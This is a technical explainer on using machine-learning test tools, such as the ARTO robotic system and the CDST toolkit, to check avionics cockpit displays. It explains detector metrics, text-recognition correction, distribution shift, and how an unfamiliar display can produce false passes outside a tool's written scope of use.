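# Keeping a machine-learning test tool for avionics displays within its intended scope of use

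## What the test tool does and what its scope of use means

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including the screens that show the crew speed, altitude and warnings. Before an aircraft flies with a new or changed display, engineers test whether the display shows the right thing in each situation. Some engineers now do part of this testing with a test tool, which is software on the ground that analyzes camera images or screenshots of the display and marks each test step as pass or fail. The display or panel in front of the camera is called the system under test. The tool contains a detector, a trained model that finds and labels items in an image, such as a warning flag or a lit button.

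A detector is reliable only on displays and in conditions like those in its training and test images. An organisation that uses such a tool therefore needs a scope of use, which is a written statement of the displays, checks and conditions for which people may rely on the tool's verdicts. Knowing how the tool gets from an image to a verdict helps people set that scope or judge an existing one.

### What a cockpit display shows, and why people check it by eye

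The primary flight display is the pilot's main source of flight information. *A Model-based Testing Approach for Cockpit Display Systems of Avionics* (Iqbal, Sartaj and colleagues, 2019) uses one as its case study. That display has a moving tape for airspeed on the left, another for altitude on the right, and an attitude indicator between them that shows the aircraft's pitch and roll. Elsewhere in the cockpit, a crew alerting system lists messages such as "Engine Fail" in colours that show how serious they are. Failure flags mark information that the crew can no longer trust, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends placing each flag where the lost information was. Control panels around the screens have lit buttons and small displays.

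Much of what the display shows depends on what the aircraft is doing. In examples from Iqbal and colleagues, a take-off memo appears while the aircraft taxis and disappears after take-off, the bank pointer turns amber in a 45-degree turn, and a radio altimeter readout appears at 2,500 feet during the descent to land. Judging whether a picture of the screen is correct therefore requires knowing the state of the flight.

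This requires a great many checks. In *Automatic Detection Technology of Large Civil Aircraft Based on Image Recognition*, Shen counts nearly a thousand messages and tens of thousands of combinations of trigger conditions for a single crew alerting system, and more when the phases of flight are included. Engineers also have to repeat the checks, and a new sensor that changes the displayed information is reason enough, according to Iqbal and colleagues. In *Technology Concept of an Automated System for Integration Testing*, Frisini, Stotz and colleagues also list new prototypes, new type certificates (a regulator's approval of an aircraft design) and major avionics changes as reasons, and point out that nobody else can use the laboratory during each round of tests.

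People have done this checking by eye because they are testing the picture itself. Engineers can record the data that go into a display, but a correct altitude in the data may still appear wrong on the screen. So a tester uses a flight simulator to put the aircraft in a particular situation and then watches the display. Shen, of the Shanghai Aircraft Design and Research Institute, writes that the tester must check the class, colour, characters and format of each message while also listening for its sound and watching the warning lights. Shen attributes deviations in the results to long overtime and fatigue, but gives no figure for how often tired engineers err.

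### From camera image to verdict

*Design of AI-Driven Computer Vision Software for Aeronautical Testing* (Barbano, Maffei and Frisini, 2024) describes the vision software of ARTO, a robotic system for cockpit testing, and follows one test step through it. The step concerns the button "AP 1", which engages an autopilot and should light up when pressed.

1. An operator or a robot arm presses the button while a camera films the whole panel.
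2. The detector processes a frame from the camera. Its training covered generic buttons in two classes, ON and OFF. In the example it returns six rectangles, five with the label OFF and one with the label ON, and a confidence score for each.
3. The software crops the frame to the ON rectangle, because the detector's output does not identify which button is lit. A text recognition model reads the lettering in the crop.
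4. An ordinary program compares the raw text with a list of possible button labels and picks the matching one, here "AP 1".
5. The tool compares the result, "AP 1" in the ON state, with the state that the test procedure requires. They agree, and the verdict is a pass.

Steps 2 and 3 use trained models. The other steps follow fixed rules, but they pass on any earlier errors and can add their own, for instance when two labels on the list differ by a single digit.

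Object detection, the technique in step 2, identifies what an item is and where it is. Developers train a neural network on many images in which people have drawn a rectangle around each item and named it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its own rectangles and names match theirs. Frisini and colleagues explain how the YOLO family of detectors, which includes ARTO's, handles a new image. The network divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts rectangles, the class of the item inside and the probability that the class is right, called the confidence score. The software then discards every rectangle whose score is below a threshold that the developers choose.

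The trained model also produces the score. A score of 0.9 means the item is there nine times in ten only if someone has checked this on similar images.

Two figures describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real items that it reports:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

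recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a set of test images contains 100 warning flags. The detector reports 95 flags, of which 90 are real. Its precision is 90/95, or about 95%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. With a higher threshold, it might report only 75 flags, 74 of them real, which would raise precision to about 99% but lower recall to 74%. Developers have to decide which kind of error is more acceptable. When Barbano and colleagues searched a long flight video for alert messages, they preferred extra reports to missed events. Their software produced 1,653 false positives and 1,043 false negatives, for a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 98.0%.

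### False passes and false alarms

Neither figure gives the error rate of the verdicts. A wrong verdict is either a false pass, where the tool passes an incorrect display, or a false alarm, where it fails a correct one. Whether a detector error causes a false pass or a false alarm depends on the test step's expected result.

Which detector errors cause a false pass depends on the test. In a test of normal flight, the correct screen has no failure flag, so a false pass occurs when the display wrongly shows a flag and the detector misses it. In a test where engineers disconnect a sensor on purpose, the correct screen has a flag, so a false pass occurs when the display omits the flag and the detector reports one anyway. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer flags but report more that are not there, which reduces false passes in the first test and increases them in the second.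 No single threshold is therefore the cautious choice for a whole test programme, and readers of a tool's documentation cannot tell from "98% recall" alone how often the tool will pass a bad screen.

A false alarm mostly wastes the time of an engineer, who checks the screen, finds it correct and may lose a little patience with the tool. After a false pass, nobody checks the screen. The tool itself never flies, but a defect it missed may, and for some displays that is very serious. *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on approving cockpit displays for transport aeroplanes, gives example severity classifications. Misleading attitude information is catastrophic on both primary displays and hazardous on one. Misleading crew alerts are generally major but can be worse. "Misleading" here means that the error is difficult or impossible for the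 crew to detect and that they take the information to be correct. A display with such a fault may look normal to a pilot, which is a good reason to find the fault on the ground.

These classes describe failures of the display and do not apply directly to the tool. A false pass does harm only if the display has a defect and every later test or review also misses it. How much a false pass matters therefore depends on whether anyone checks the same thing again. This also matters for tool qualification, the process that gives enough confidence in a tool to rely on its output without a separate check. *An Augmented Reality Environment for Testing Cockpit Display Systems*, a paper by researchers from the Turkish defence company ASELSAN and Istanbul Technical University, takes the strict view that all automation makes errors, so people should supervise any automation that affects flight safety.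 That is safe advice, but close supervision takes up much of the time that the tool was meant to save.

### Checking against an explicit model of the display

A test tool can also work without a trained detector by taking the screen layout from the display's design file, as the toolkit *CDST* does (Sartaj, Iqbal and Khan, 2020). Designers draw many cockpit displays in VAPS XT, a program that exports the position, size and other properties of every widget (a graphical element such as the altitude tape). CDST uses these coordinates to cut each widget out of a screenshot or camera image, and text recognition software then reads the value in the cut-out.

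Engineers describe the expected state with constraints written in a formal language. One constraint requires the airspeed to be between 0 and 50 while the aircraft taxis. The engineers also supply a diagram of the states of a flight, from standing through climb and cruise to landing. The toolkit uses the diagram to generate routes, runs them in a flight simulator, and captures an image of the display every second. It extracts values from each image, and a value that breaks a constraint for the current flight state may indicate a bug.

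Sartaj and colleagues tried the toolkit on a primary flight display that they had developed with an industrial partner. They wrote 24 constraints and ran 20 scenarios, which produced 16,500 images. Twelve constraints failed. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and traced them to three faults, one each in the airspeed tape, the altimeter tape and the attitude indicator. On one computer, the image processing took a little under three hours and the evaluation took about two more. The researchers say, from their experience with test engineers, that the same work usually takes over a week by hand, but they did not time it.

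The 2019 study by Iqbal and colleagues, which introduced the method, reported 18 faults. Three were major: an airspeed tape that ran past its maximum of 200 during descent, two turn indicators that showed turns in opposite directions, and an altimeter that stood still for a few seconds at take-off. Thirteen came from functions that a domain expert had asked for in the constraints but nobody had yet built into the display. The paper does not account for the remaining two. Neither study planted known faults to see how many the method would miss, so both show that it finds real defects but not how often it gives a false pass.

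CDST and a trained detector behave differently when the display changes. If designers move the altitude tape and nobody loads the new design file, CDST will cut out the wrong piece of the screen. The text recognition will then probably return nonsense, a constraint will fail, and an engineer will investigate. A trained detector may well find the tape in its new place, which is convenient when the change is harmless. But it will also return an answer for a display its developers never considered, and that answer may match the expected state by accident.

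A trained detector can be useful because screen design files, which CDST relies on, don't include physical buttons or levers. In 2020, CDST could also read only files from VAPS XT. Camera images are a further difficulty because light and angle vary between frames. CDST also has a learned component. It uses an explicit model to determine where to look and what to expect, but it reads text with Tesseract, a recognition engine that relies on statistics. Sartaj and colleagues acknowledge that Tesseract makes mistakes, and Barbano and colleagues stopped using it for live cockpit images because each image needed too much preparation.

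### Outside the scope, or unlike the training data

With an explicit model, the design file and the constraints already define much of what the tool can check. A trained detector has no such description, so people have to write one. The two questions about any input are then whether it falls within the written scope and whether it resembles the images on which the developers trained and tested the model. An input that does not resemble those images is out of distribution.

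Whether an image is within scope is a separate question from whether it resembles the images the developers collected. People wrote the scope, possibly in a hurry or with the next contract in mind, while resemblance depends on which images the developers happened to collect. Both in-scope and out-of-scope images include some that resemble the collected images and some that don't.

| | Like the training and test data | Unlike the training and test data |
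|---|---|---|
| **Within the written scope** | The lit "AP 1" button on the panel from the training images, in ordinary laboratory light | A rare alert message in a dark cockpit, on an aircraft that the scope names |
| **Outside the written scope** | The amber low-speed band of another aircraft type, which looks the same but starts at a different speed | A head-up display, whose symbols appear over the pilot's view through the windscreen |

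Barbano and colleagues trained a detector on 16 kinds of item to analyse flight videos, and one of these was a rare message. Their images contained 8,994 examples of a display that is switched on, but only 18 of an item called "Alert Message 5". They set aside a tenth of the images for the final test, which would leave about two examples of that message. Eighteen examples cannot represent many combinations of light, glare and camera noise, and two cannot support any claim about recall. Light matters in this cockpit, where the character error rate (the share of characters that text recognition gets wrong) reached about 40% in bad conditions before any correction. A scope of "all alert messages, in all flights of this aircraft" would include Alert Message 5 at night, although there is almost no evidence to support a verdict on it. Such a scope is broader than the data can support. An operational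 design domain, which lists operating parameters and their permitted ranges, is one way to define the scope precisely enough to compare it with the data.

The tool can pass a defective low-speed band even when its detector makes no mistake. Many displays show this band as a coloured bar beside the airspeed tape when the aircraft is getting slow. For approach and landing, the FAA recommends starting the cue at the landing reference speed or at most 5 knots below it, and prefers amber for the band above the stall warning speed. Some FAA-approved displays have a white cue below 1.3 times the stall speed, amber below 1.2 times and red below 1.1 times. A detector trained on one of these displays may find the amber bar on another with high confidence and in the right place. The error is in the expected state, which still describes the first display. If a fault makes the second aircraft's bar turn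 amber at the speed that was correct for the first, the tool passes the defective display.

Software that compares incoming images with the training data might flag the dark cockpit, but it will almost certainly miss the low-speed band, because nothing in that image is unusual. A person who checks the aircraft type against the written scope will reject the low-speed band immediately but accept the dark cockpit.

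## A published cockpit-testing system and the conditions behind its accuracy

ARTO (Automated Robotics for Testing Optimization), the robotic system that presses "AP 1" and checks its light, is a useful case because its developers have published error figures along with the conditions in which they obtained them. The Italian software company TXT develops ARTO and designed it with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo. ARTO's text recognition gets about 3% of characters wrong in one published setting and up to about 40% in another, so a single accuracy figure would mean very little.

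### The 2022 concept

Frisini and colleagues described ARTO in 2022 as a design for the test laboratory of a civil tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The laboratory connects the real displays and controls to a flight simulation. In the design, a robot arm replaces the pilot's seat and moves to stored coordinates while a camera films the screens.

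The vision software first found the screens by blurring a greyscale version of the image, keeping the brightest areas and looking for large rectangles, which required no trained model. A YOLOv4 detector then located three sections of the screen content: the engine and crew alerting area, the map, and the menu bar of the flight management system. Frisini and colleagues were still trying out techniques for the individual indicators inside those sections, but they already had a working program for the landing gear indicators.

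The detector reached a mean average precision of 98.64%. Average precision summarises, for one class of item, how precise a detector stays as its threshold drops and its recall rises, and the mean is taken over the classes. A reported rectangle counted as right if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 50%, measured as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both rectangles / area inside at least one of them

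A rectangle of the right size can sit a third of its width too far to the left and still reach 50%. That is accurate enough for finding a map on a screen. Frisini and colleagues took the 98.64% figure from the training process, did not say how many images they used, reported no separate test set, and left trials of the working system for later. The figure is evidence that YOLOv4 can learn to find three large and distinctive regions, but it does not show whether the contents of those regions are correct.

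### Separate detectors for separate cameras

Barbano and colleagues presented the later vision software in Marseille in September 2024. By then the developers were working in an A320 simulator cockpit, and they also used the software to search recordings from flight tests of a new prototype with three wide touchscreens.

The detector was now YOLOv8n, the smallest of its family, with about 3 million parameters. It comes already trained on 80 classes of generic objects, and developers fine-tune it by continuing the training with their own images. Barbano and colleagues chose a small model for speed, and thought it would be enough because levers, switches and display elements are usually standard between prototypes. That may be true, but they did not test it by measuring how well a model trained on one cockpit performed on another. They fine-tuned a separate set of weights (the network's parameters)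 for each camera and job, and split each set of images into 70% for training, 20% for validation during development and 10% for the final test.

| Model | What it finds | Images | Final test images (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, A320 simulator | The primary flight display and two positions of the glideslope marker | about 600 | about 60 |
| Camera on the robot arm, A320 simulator | Lit and unlit buttons, landing gear lights | about 1,800 | about 180 |
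| Flight video, prototype aircraft | 16 classes of screens, flags, alerts and failures | about 4,700 | about 470 |

The fixed-camera model has three classes, but in effect it only chooses between two options on one familiar screen. It has to tell whether the marker for the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, is "close" or "far", and the images contain 297 examples of each position. The third class, the primary flight display, appears in practically every image, and the software does not yet need to detect it. The test set of about 60 photographs is limited evidence that the model can do even this easier task.

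For the robot-arm camera, most classes had perfect scores on the test images. The exception was the generic unlit button, with a precision of about 97% and an F1 score of 98.5%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These two values imply a recall of nearly 100%, so the detector found the unlit buttons but also reported some that were not there. A tenth of the 2,711 unlit buttons in the data is about 271, so there would be about eight extra reports. Barbano and colleagues want the model to distinguish lit and unlit buttons better, so some of the eight were probably lit buttons labeled as unlit. This error causes a false alarm in the "AP 1" step, but a false pass in a step where a light has to go out.

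### How dictionary correction works

The software reads text with PaddleOCR, a recognition model from the Chinese company Baidu, without any fine-tuning. The model tends to confuse letters that look alike. In a noisy image, the dot of an "i" merges with the stroke below and the letter looks like an "l". "E" and "F" are also easy to confuse, so the alert "Engine Fail" may be read as "Fnglne Fall".

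Dictionary correction repairs this with a list of every message that the display can show. The program counts how many single-character edits separate the raw text from each entry, here three, and converts the result into a similarity score. Barbano and colleagues put the similarity of this pair at 70 out of 100. The usual formula in the FuzzyWuzzy library, which they used, gives a slightly higher value:

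similarity = 100 × 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts = 100 × 2 × 8 / 22 ≈ 73

The threshold for accepting a match in flight video is 70, so this misreading only just qualifies.

A similarity threshold low enough to accept "Fnglne Fall" as "Engine Fail" is also low enough for the tool to confuse real messages with each other. Barbano and colleagues identify "DC Gen 1", "DC Gen 2" and "DC Gen 3", which refer to different generators, as a weak point. Any two of these share seven of their eight characters, which gives a similarity of 88, higher than that between "Engine Fail" and its misreading.

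The program uses text colour to narrow down the possible messages. It isolates the bright pixels of the text, averages their colour and ranks red, yellow, cyan and white by how close they are to that average. Each colour has its own list of messages, and "Engine Fail" is only on the yellow one. The program searches the list for the most probable colour first, which is faster and rules out many wrong matches. This method cannot distinguish between similar messages of the same colour.

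Barbano and colleagues write that, for flight video, the program chooses among several candidates by selecting the first message that reaches a score of 70, going through the lists in order of colour and then in alphanumeric order. Taken literally, this rule would change a correctly read "DC Gen 2" to "DC Gen 1" if both are on the same list, because "DC Gen 1" comes first and scores 88. The actual program may well pick the highest score instead. Anyone who relies on such a tool should find out which rule it uses, since the literal one would pass a display that reports the wrong generator.

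Even a program that always picks the best match can miss a misspelling on the display. Suppose a software defect makes the display show "Engine Fall". The similarity to "Engine Fail" is 91, so the program corrects the spelling and the test step passes. Dictionary correction treats every odd character as a reading error, so a tool that uses it cannot check the spelling of messages. The scope of use should exclude that check or assign it to a person.

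The developers added a safeguard for red messages, which mark the most serious alerts and are hard to read in a dark cockpit, even for people. If the detector finds the message area and the text is probably red, but nothing on the red list matches, the program records the message as "detected but not recognized" so that the engineer knows which part of the video to watch. The program does the same for flags with unreadable text.

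### The 30% rule

The flight video has 30 frames per second, and the detector processes each one separately. The software discards any frame in which it doesn't find exactly two screens, then combines each second into one result. An item counts as present if the detector found it in at least 30% of the analysed frames, which is nine out of 30 when no frame is missing. The software stores the share of frames as a confidence score, so an alert found in 12 of 30 frames gets 0.4. This score measures how steadily the detector found the item and is separate from the detector's own confidence in each rectangle.

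Because the threshold is so low, a real alert is recorded even if glare hides it for most of the second. However, a false detection also needs to appear in only nine frames to be recorded, and a fault that lasts a quarter of a second is left out. The rule works best against errors that change from one frame to the next, such as camera noise. If the camera angle makes an "i" look like an "l", all thirty frames will probably contain the same mistake.

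Live tests use a related method, in which the software analyses eight frames per second from each camera. It allows a certain number of failed checks because the speed or altitude that a test step requires may appear only seconds after the step begins. Barbano and colleagues do not give this number, which matters because a display that is wrong for a few seconds and then recovers could pass. The altimeter that froze at take-off in the study by Iqbal and colleagues had roughly this kind of fault.

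### Character error rates in three settings

Barbano and colleagues used PaddleOCR for three jobs. In the simplest, a fixed camera faced the A320's control and display unit, a small screen with a keypad, and the software checked page titles and GPS positions. In the second, the software made ten checks on several panels during a landing with the autopilot engaged. Four of these checks, such as whether the altitude had reached 200 feet, used text recognition alone. The other six, such as whether the landing gear lights were green, began with the detector. The third job was the search for alert messages in flight video.

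| Setting | Camera and light | Character error rate before correction | Reported result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one unit | Fixed camera, steady light, few texts | about 3% | Nearly 100% of the text correct |
| Integration test (landing) | One fixed camera and one on the robot arm; distance and brightness vary | about 10% | No figure |
| Flight video | Fixed camera above the pilot's seat; light changes during the flight | up to about 40% | Precision 96.8%, recall 98.0% for alert messages |

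Most of the errors behind the 3% were missing spaces, which a dictionary can easily correct. Barbano and colleagues report that ARTO performed the landing procedure correctly and repeatedly, but they call this a qualitative judgement and do not count the runs or the failed checks.

The 40% needs some care, because the formula in the paper is unusual:

character error rate = 100 × T / (T + C)

T is the number of edits needed to turn the detected text into the real text, and C is the total number of characters. The printed formula divides T by T + C, whereas the usual one divides T by C alone. The choice makes little difference at an error rate of 3%, but at 40% the printed formula means two edits for every three characters. Even under the usual formula, a message with 40% of its characters wrong has a similarity of about 60, below the threshold of 70, so dictionary correction cannot correct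 a typical message in the worst light. The recall of 98.0% suggests that such light was rare in the video used to measure it.

The three error rates do not isolate the effect of worse light. Barbano and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise from 3% to 10% to distance, brightness and moving items, but the cameras also differed. The fixed camera has 18.4 megapixels, while the one on the robot arm has at most 2 for colour images. The texts and tasks were different too, and the flight video came from another aircraft. A controlled experiment would film the same messages with the same camera and change only the light. Without one, other laboratories cannot use 10% as the error allowance for a moving camera.

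Barbano and colleagues scored their models only on cockpits they had trained them for. They plan a generic model for the main components of different cockpits, but the published scores come from the A320 simulator and the prototype.

### What the 98.3% accuracy counts

For flight video, Barbano and colleagues also report an accuracy of 98.3%, the share of all decisions that were right. This figure comes from one long video, which they present as an example. They compared the messages the software reported with the flight data the aircraft's systems recorded.

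The accuracy makes the software look better than it is because every second in which a message is correctly not reported counts as a correct decision. Suppose the software reports the white message "Cabin Call" for a few seconds when the flight data contain no such message. Those seconds are false positives, but every second in which "Cabin Call" is in neither the data nor the software's report is a true negative. The same applies to the other messages. In total, there are 107,712 true negatives, 1,653 false positives and 1,043 false negatives. The precision and recall imply about 50,000 true positives.

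With these numbers, software that never reported any message would still be right in about 68% of cases. If the true negatives are left out, the real software is right in about 95% of the rest:

50,000 / (50,000 + 1,653 + 1,043) ≈ 95%

If the flight had been uneventful for much longer, with ten times as many true negatives and the same errors, accuracy would have risen to about 99.8%. Precision and recall do not have this problem, because neither uses true negatives.

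Counting by the second also hides how many messages the software missed entirely. The 1,043 false negatives amount to about 17 minutes of missed message time, which could be one message missed for 17 minutes or a thousand messages each found a second late. An engineer would not mind the delays very much, but would want to know the number of messages missed entirely to judge the tool for testing. Barbano and colleagues do not report that number.

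The comparison is also valid only if the display was correct. If the flight data contained an alert that the screen failed to show, the software would be scored with a false negative for correctly finding nothing. So the scores measure how well the software reads a working display. To measure false passes, the developers would need displays with known defects, and none of the three settings included any.

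Barbano and colleagues argue that the software has a lower error rate than human operators, whose attention drops after hours of repetitive work. They may be right, but they did not have a person analyse the same video. Their claim that the software saves time is easier to accept. It takes about an hour to analyse an hour of video, and they estimate that an operator would take three or four hours.

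### ARTO since 2024

The first working version of ARTO relied on the camera alone to judge whether the robot had really pressed a button or moved a lever. Dardano, Rocco and Frisini (2025), in *Force-Driven Validation for Collaborative Robotics in Automated Avionics Testing*, later trained models to judge this from force measurements. If "AP 1" stays dark, it is hard to tell from the camera image whether the button is defective or the robot missed it, so the force signal could prevent some false alarms.

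Dardano and colleagues collected more than 4,330 labelled actions in an A320 simulator and trained a separate model for each kind of control. The F1 scores ranged from 95.2% for knobs to 98.5% for the landing gear lever. For buttons, the models did better on raw forces than on forces rescaled to a common range. Rescaling helps a model generalise, as Dardano and colleagues note, but it removes the differences in force that distinguish one button from another. They accepted a model that fits these particular buttons more closely. They also chose some signal-processing thresholds by trial, and warn that these may suit only this robot and its settings.

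The same researchers place ARTO at technology readiness level 5 to 6, up from 1 to 2 in 2022. The scale measures a system's maturity, not its error rate. It runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for systems proven in operation, and the middle levels mean trials in a realistic environment.

TXT now sells the system. TXT Group's *ARTO Suite*, an undated product page, lists a Creator for building the basic robot, vision and sound functions, a Designer for assembling them into test procedures, and a Player for running the procedures. The page has no accuracy figures or scope of use. A buyer who builds new vision functions in the Creator will need evidence for those functions, because the 2024 scores are for detectors that TXT trained for its own cameras and cockpits.

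### Comparable tools in cars and military aircraft

The US Air Force has looked at the same idea for the A-10, an attack aircraft introduced in 1972. Its 309th Software Engineering Group maintains the software for the aircraft's multi-function display. Testing alone can delay a one-line change to that software by up to two years, according to the award summary for a CrowdAI project. CrowdAI proposed to analyse video of the display and compare it with the commands that the flight computer had sent. That comparison could reveal when the screen does not match its data, a kind of defect that ARTO's flight-video evaluation assumed was absent.

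The summary describes plans from around the aircraft's fiftieth year and contains no results. In the first phase, CrowdAI was to give a demonstration and find out whether the Air Force's data were suitable. Model training would follow in a second phase. The two years cover all testing, and looking at the screen is only one part of that, so the possible saving is unknown.

*Advancing Cockpit Safety* (Johnson, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) presents a deep learning framework that finds gauges and infers their readings in different helicopter types. It is designed for low-cost flight monitoring, so it reports readings without judging whether they are correct. Training on several types is a sensible way to widen a model's scope, but only a test on a type left out of the training would show how the model handles an unfamiliar cockpit.

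Car makers have a similar problem with instrument clusters and infotainment screens, and the published designs resemble ARTO's. *Vision-Based Framework for Automated Testing of Automotive HMI Systems Using Deep Learning* (Lad, Mehrotra and Mishra, 2026) describes a system that records the screens with high-resolution cameras and combines text recognition and object detection with a network that classifies the whole screen. This part of the system only observes the screens. A proposed second phase would add a simulator to generate user inputs and vehicle network data, so that the tool could also check how the screens respond.

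*ARIA* (2026), published in September, describes a different approach, for infotainment systems that run on Android. Four agents built on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, carry out test scripts written for people. The agents work only through the visible interface, so a test does not depend on the software's internal structure and should survive changes to it. That flexibility makes a scope of use harder to write. A user of ARTO can at least ask which cockpit the training images came from and how many showed a given alert. A general-purpose language model usually comes without such details about its training data, so its user would have to establish the scope almost entirely through testing.

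## How a detector fails on a display it was not trained for

ARTO's published scores come from cockpits for which its developers had collected training images. A team with a different aircraft cannot tell from these scores, however high, how much of that accuracy will remain on its own displays, because a test score measures a detector's performance on a particular set of images.

### A test score is an average over one display's images

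Let x be an image, y the correct answer for that image and f(x) the detector's answer. The loss L is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. If display A produces the combination of x and y with probability p_A(x, y), the expected error on display A is

R_A = sum over all (x, y) of p_A(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Nobody can add up all possible images. Developers instead take a sample of test images from display A and calculate the share of wrong answers, which approaches R_A as the sample grows. Display B has different probabilities:

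R_B = sum over all (x, y) of p_B(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Both formulas use the same detector f, but they differ in how often each image occurs and, for some images, in the correct answer. Testing on more images from display A improves the estimate of R_A but doesn't bring it closer to R_B.

Suppose a detector gets 1% of images wrong in ordinary light and 40% wrong in a dark cockpit. If 5% of the test images are dark, the expected error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. If half of the images from the next aircraft are dark, the same detector's expected error is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40%, or 20.5%. The developers could predict this increase because they know both error rates, but they have no error rate for a symbol that display A never shows.

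Statistics does offer a general guarantee:

|R_A − R_B| ≤ D(A, B)

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p_A and p_B. It is 0 if the two displays produce the same images with the same answers equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same image with the same answer. Two displays with different fonts have hardly any images in common, so D is close to 1 and R_B could have almost any value. The detector may still do very well on display B, because a good network ignores many differences that don't matter, but someone has to measure its performance on display B to find out.

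Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, want the test data for an aviation model to come from the same distribution as its operational design domain, with each condition in its expected proportion. In their example, a runway detector for automatic landing had an estimated failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000 on simulated approaches from up to 4 nautical miles away, far above the 1 in 10,000 allowed. They suggest that the developers could meet the requirement by activating the same detector only within 2 nautical miles. The numbers are only illustrative because they deliberately stopped the calculation early. Still, whether a network meets the requirement could depend on which images it is given.

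### Changes in appearance, symbols and meaning

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. On cockpit displays it takes three forms: new appearances, new symbols and new meanings. New appearances and new symbols change which images x occur, while a new meaning gives the same image a different label y.

A change in appearance does not change the symbols or their meanings. Display B shows the same red flag as display A, but in a narrower font, at a lower resolution or behind glare. The network calculates different values from the new pixels, and the flag's confidence score may fall. If it falls below the threshold, the detector does not report the flag. Text recognition also gets worse, as it did in ARTO's badly lit flight videos.

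A new symbol is one the detector has no class for. Display B might have a gauge that display A lacks, such as one for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sharper camera or better light would not help the detector identify it.

A change of meaning is the hardest to notice because the image can be identical. For example, the amber low-speed band starts at a different speed on another aircraft. Meaning can also change within one cockpit. On the A320's autopilot panel, a lit button means a function is on. On the overhead panel, many buttons show a white "OFF" light when the crew has switched a system off, and stay dark in normal operation. A detector with the generic class "button ON" can report a lit button correctly on both panels, but a later rule that treats every lit button as an active system would produce an error. Retraining the detector would not fix this,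 because the rule specifies the wrong expected state.

### Why an unfamiliar symbol gets a familiar label, or none

A YOLO-type detector can only answer with a class from its list. For each position in the image, the network calculates a set of feature values, h1, h2 and so on. One might respond to red areas and another to straight edges, although real features are rarely so easy to name. For each class k, the network then calculates a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

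z_k = b_k + w_k1 × h1 + w_k2 × h2 + …

score_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that areas with a red flag get a high "red flag" score and other areas in the training images get a low one. YOLOv8, the version in ARTO, has no class for "something else". It scores each class separately and uses the highest score as its confidence.

Suppose the detector has classes for red and yellow flags, and the developers set the threshold at 0.5. Display B puts a red frame around any out-of-range value, which display A never did. The frame is a red rectangle with characters inside, so it shares many features with a red flag. If the weighted sum for "red flag" is 2.2, the score is 0.90 and the tool records a red flag. A thin white arc shares few features with either flag. If both sums are about −3, both scores are about 0.05 and the detector returns nothing.

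The 0.90 measures how strongly the image activates the features of a red flag, not how closely the symbol resembles the training images as a whole. If a bolder frame doubled the feature values, the weighted sum would rise to about 4.4 (ignoring the constant) and the score to 0.99, although the symbol would be no more of a red flag. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of this family of detectors, warns that their confidence values are not necessarily calibrated measures of uncertainty, and that high-confidence predictions may be wrong when the data differ from the training data. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* that developers often add a filter for unfamiliar inputs as a safeguard.

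In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often each outcome occurs in ordinary photographs. They trained YOLOv8 on 20 everyday classes and then gave it images that contained none of them. Some of the unknown objects resembled a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse or a laptop resembles a television, and others did not. For the group least like the known classes, they used a second YOLOv8 model trained on images of road traffic. A simple filter then used the class scores to mark some detections as unknown.

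| Unknown objects | Given a known label | Correctly marked as unknown | Not detected (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to a known class | 32.3% | 11.0% | about 57% |
| Less similar | 18.7% | 5.7% | about 76% |
| Least similar (traffic model) | 4.6% | 1.0% | about 94% |

The filter can only act on objects the detector has already found. Without the filter, the objects in the third column would also have kept their known labels, so about 43% of the lookalikes would have been mislabeled. The traffic model was also less accurate on its own classes, which may partly explain the last row.

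These percentages will not hold for cockpits, but the pattern probably will, since it follows from how the scoring works. Cockpit designers use a few colours and simple shapes, so a new symbol will often resemble an old one. Wrong labels may therefore be a bigger problem on cockpit displays than in photographs of animals and furniture. Lookalikes cause errors even among known classes. *GUIPilot* (2025), a test tool for phone apps that also uses YOLOv8, was less accurate on input boxes because they resemble buttons. In the test images for ARTO's flight-video model, Barbano and colleagues found one "Alert Message 2" labelled as "Alert Message 4" and one switched-off screen labelled as a failure.

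Detectors also have no built-in way to recognize when an input is outside their scope. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv8 model to find a runway only when the aircraft was inside a defined approach corridor. Their test images also contained 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the corridor. The model detected more than half of them, although such runways were never targets in its training. This may be welcome in a landing system, but a test tool that behaves this way will keep producing verdicts outside its scope that look the same as those within it.

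### Checks that pass when the detector finds nothing

When a test step requires "no red flag", the program checks that the detector's output contains none. An output with no detections at all satisfies this rule.

If the display wrongly shows a flag, the probability that the tool passes it is

P(false pass) = 1 − recall on this display, for this flag

With a recall of 98%, the tool would pass 2% of such faults. If recall on another display fell to 35%, it would pass 65% of them, and nothing in the log would distinguish those passes from the correct ones.

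A test programme might have 200 steps, of which 180 require that no flag is present and 20 require one. If the detector recognises none of the flags on a new display, the tool passes all 180 absence checks, including any where the display wrongly shows a flag, and fails the other 20. An engineer who looks at those 20 failures will soon find the cause. But if someone runs only the normal-flight part of the programme, where every step requires that no flag is present, the tool gets a perfect score even though it cannot detect any of the display's flags.

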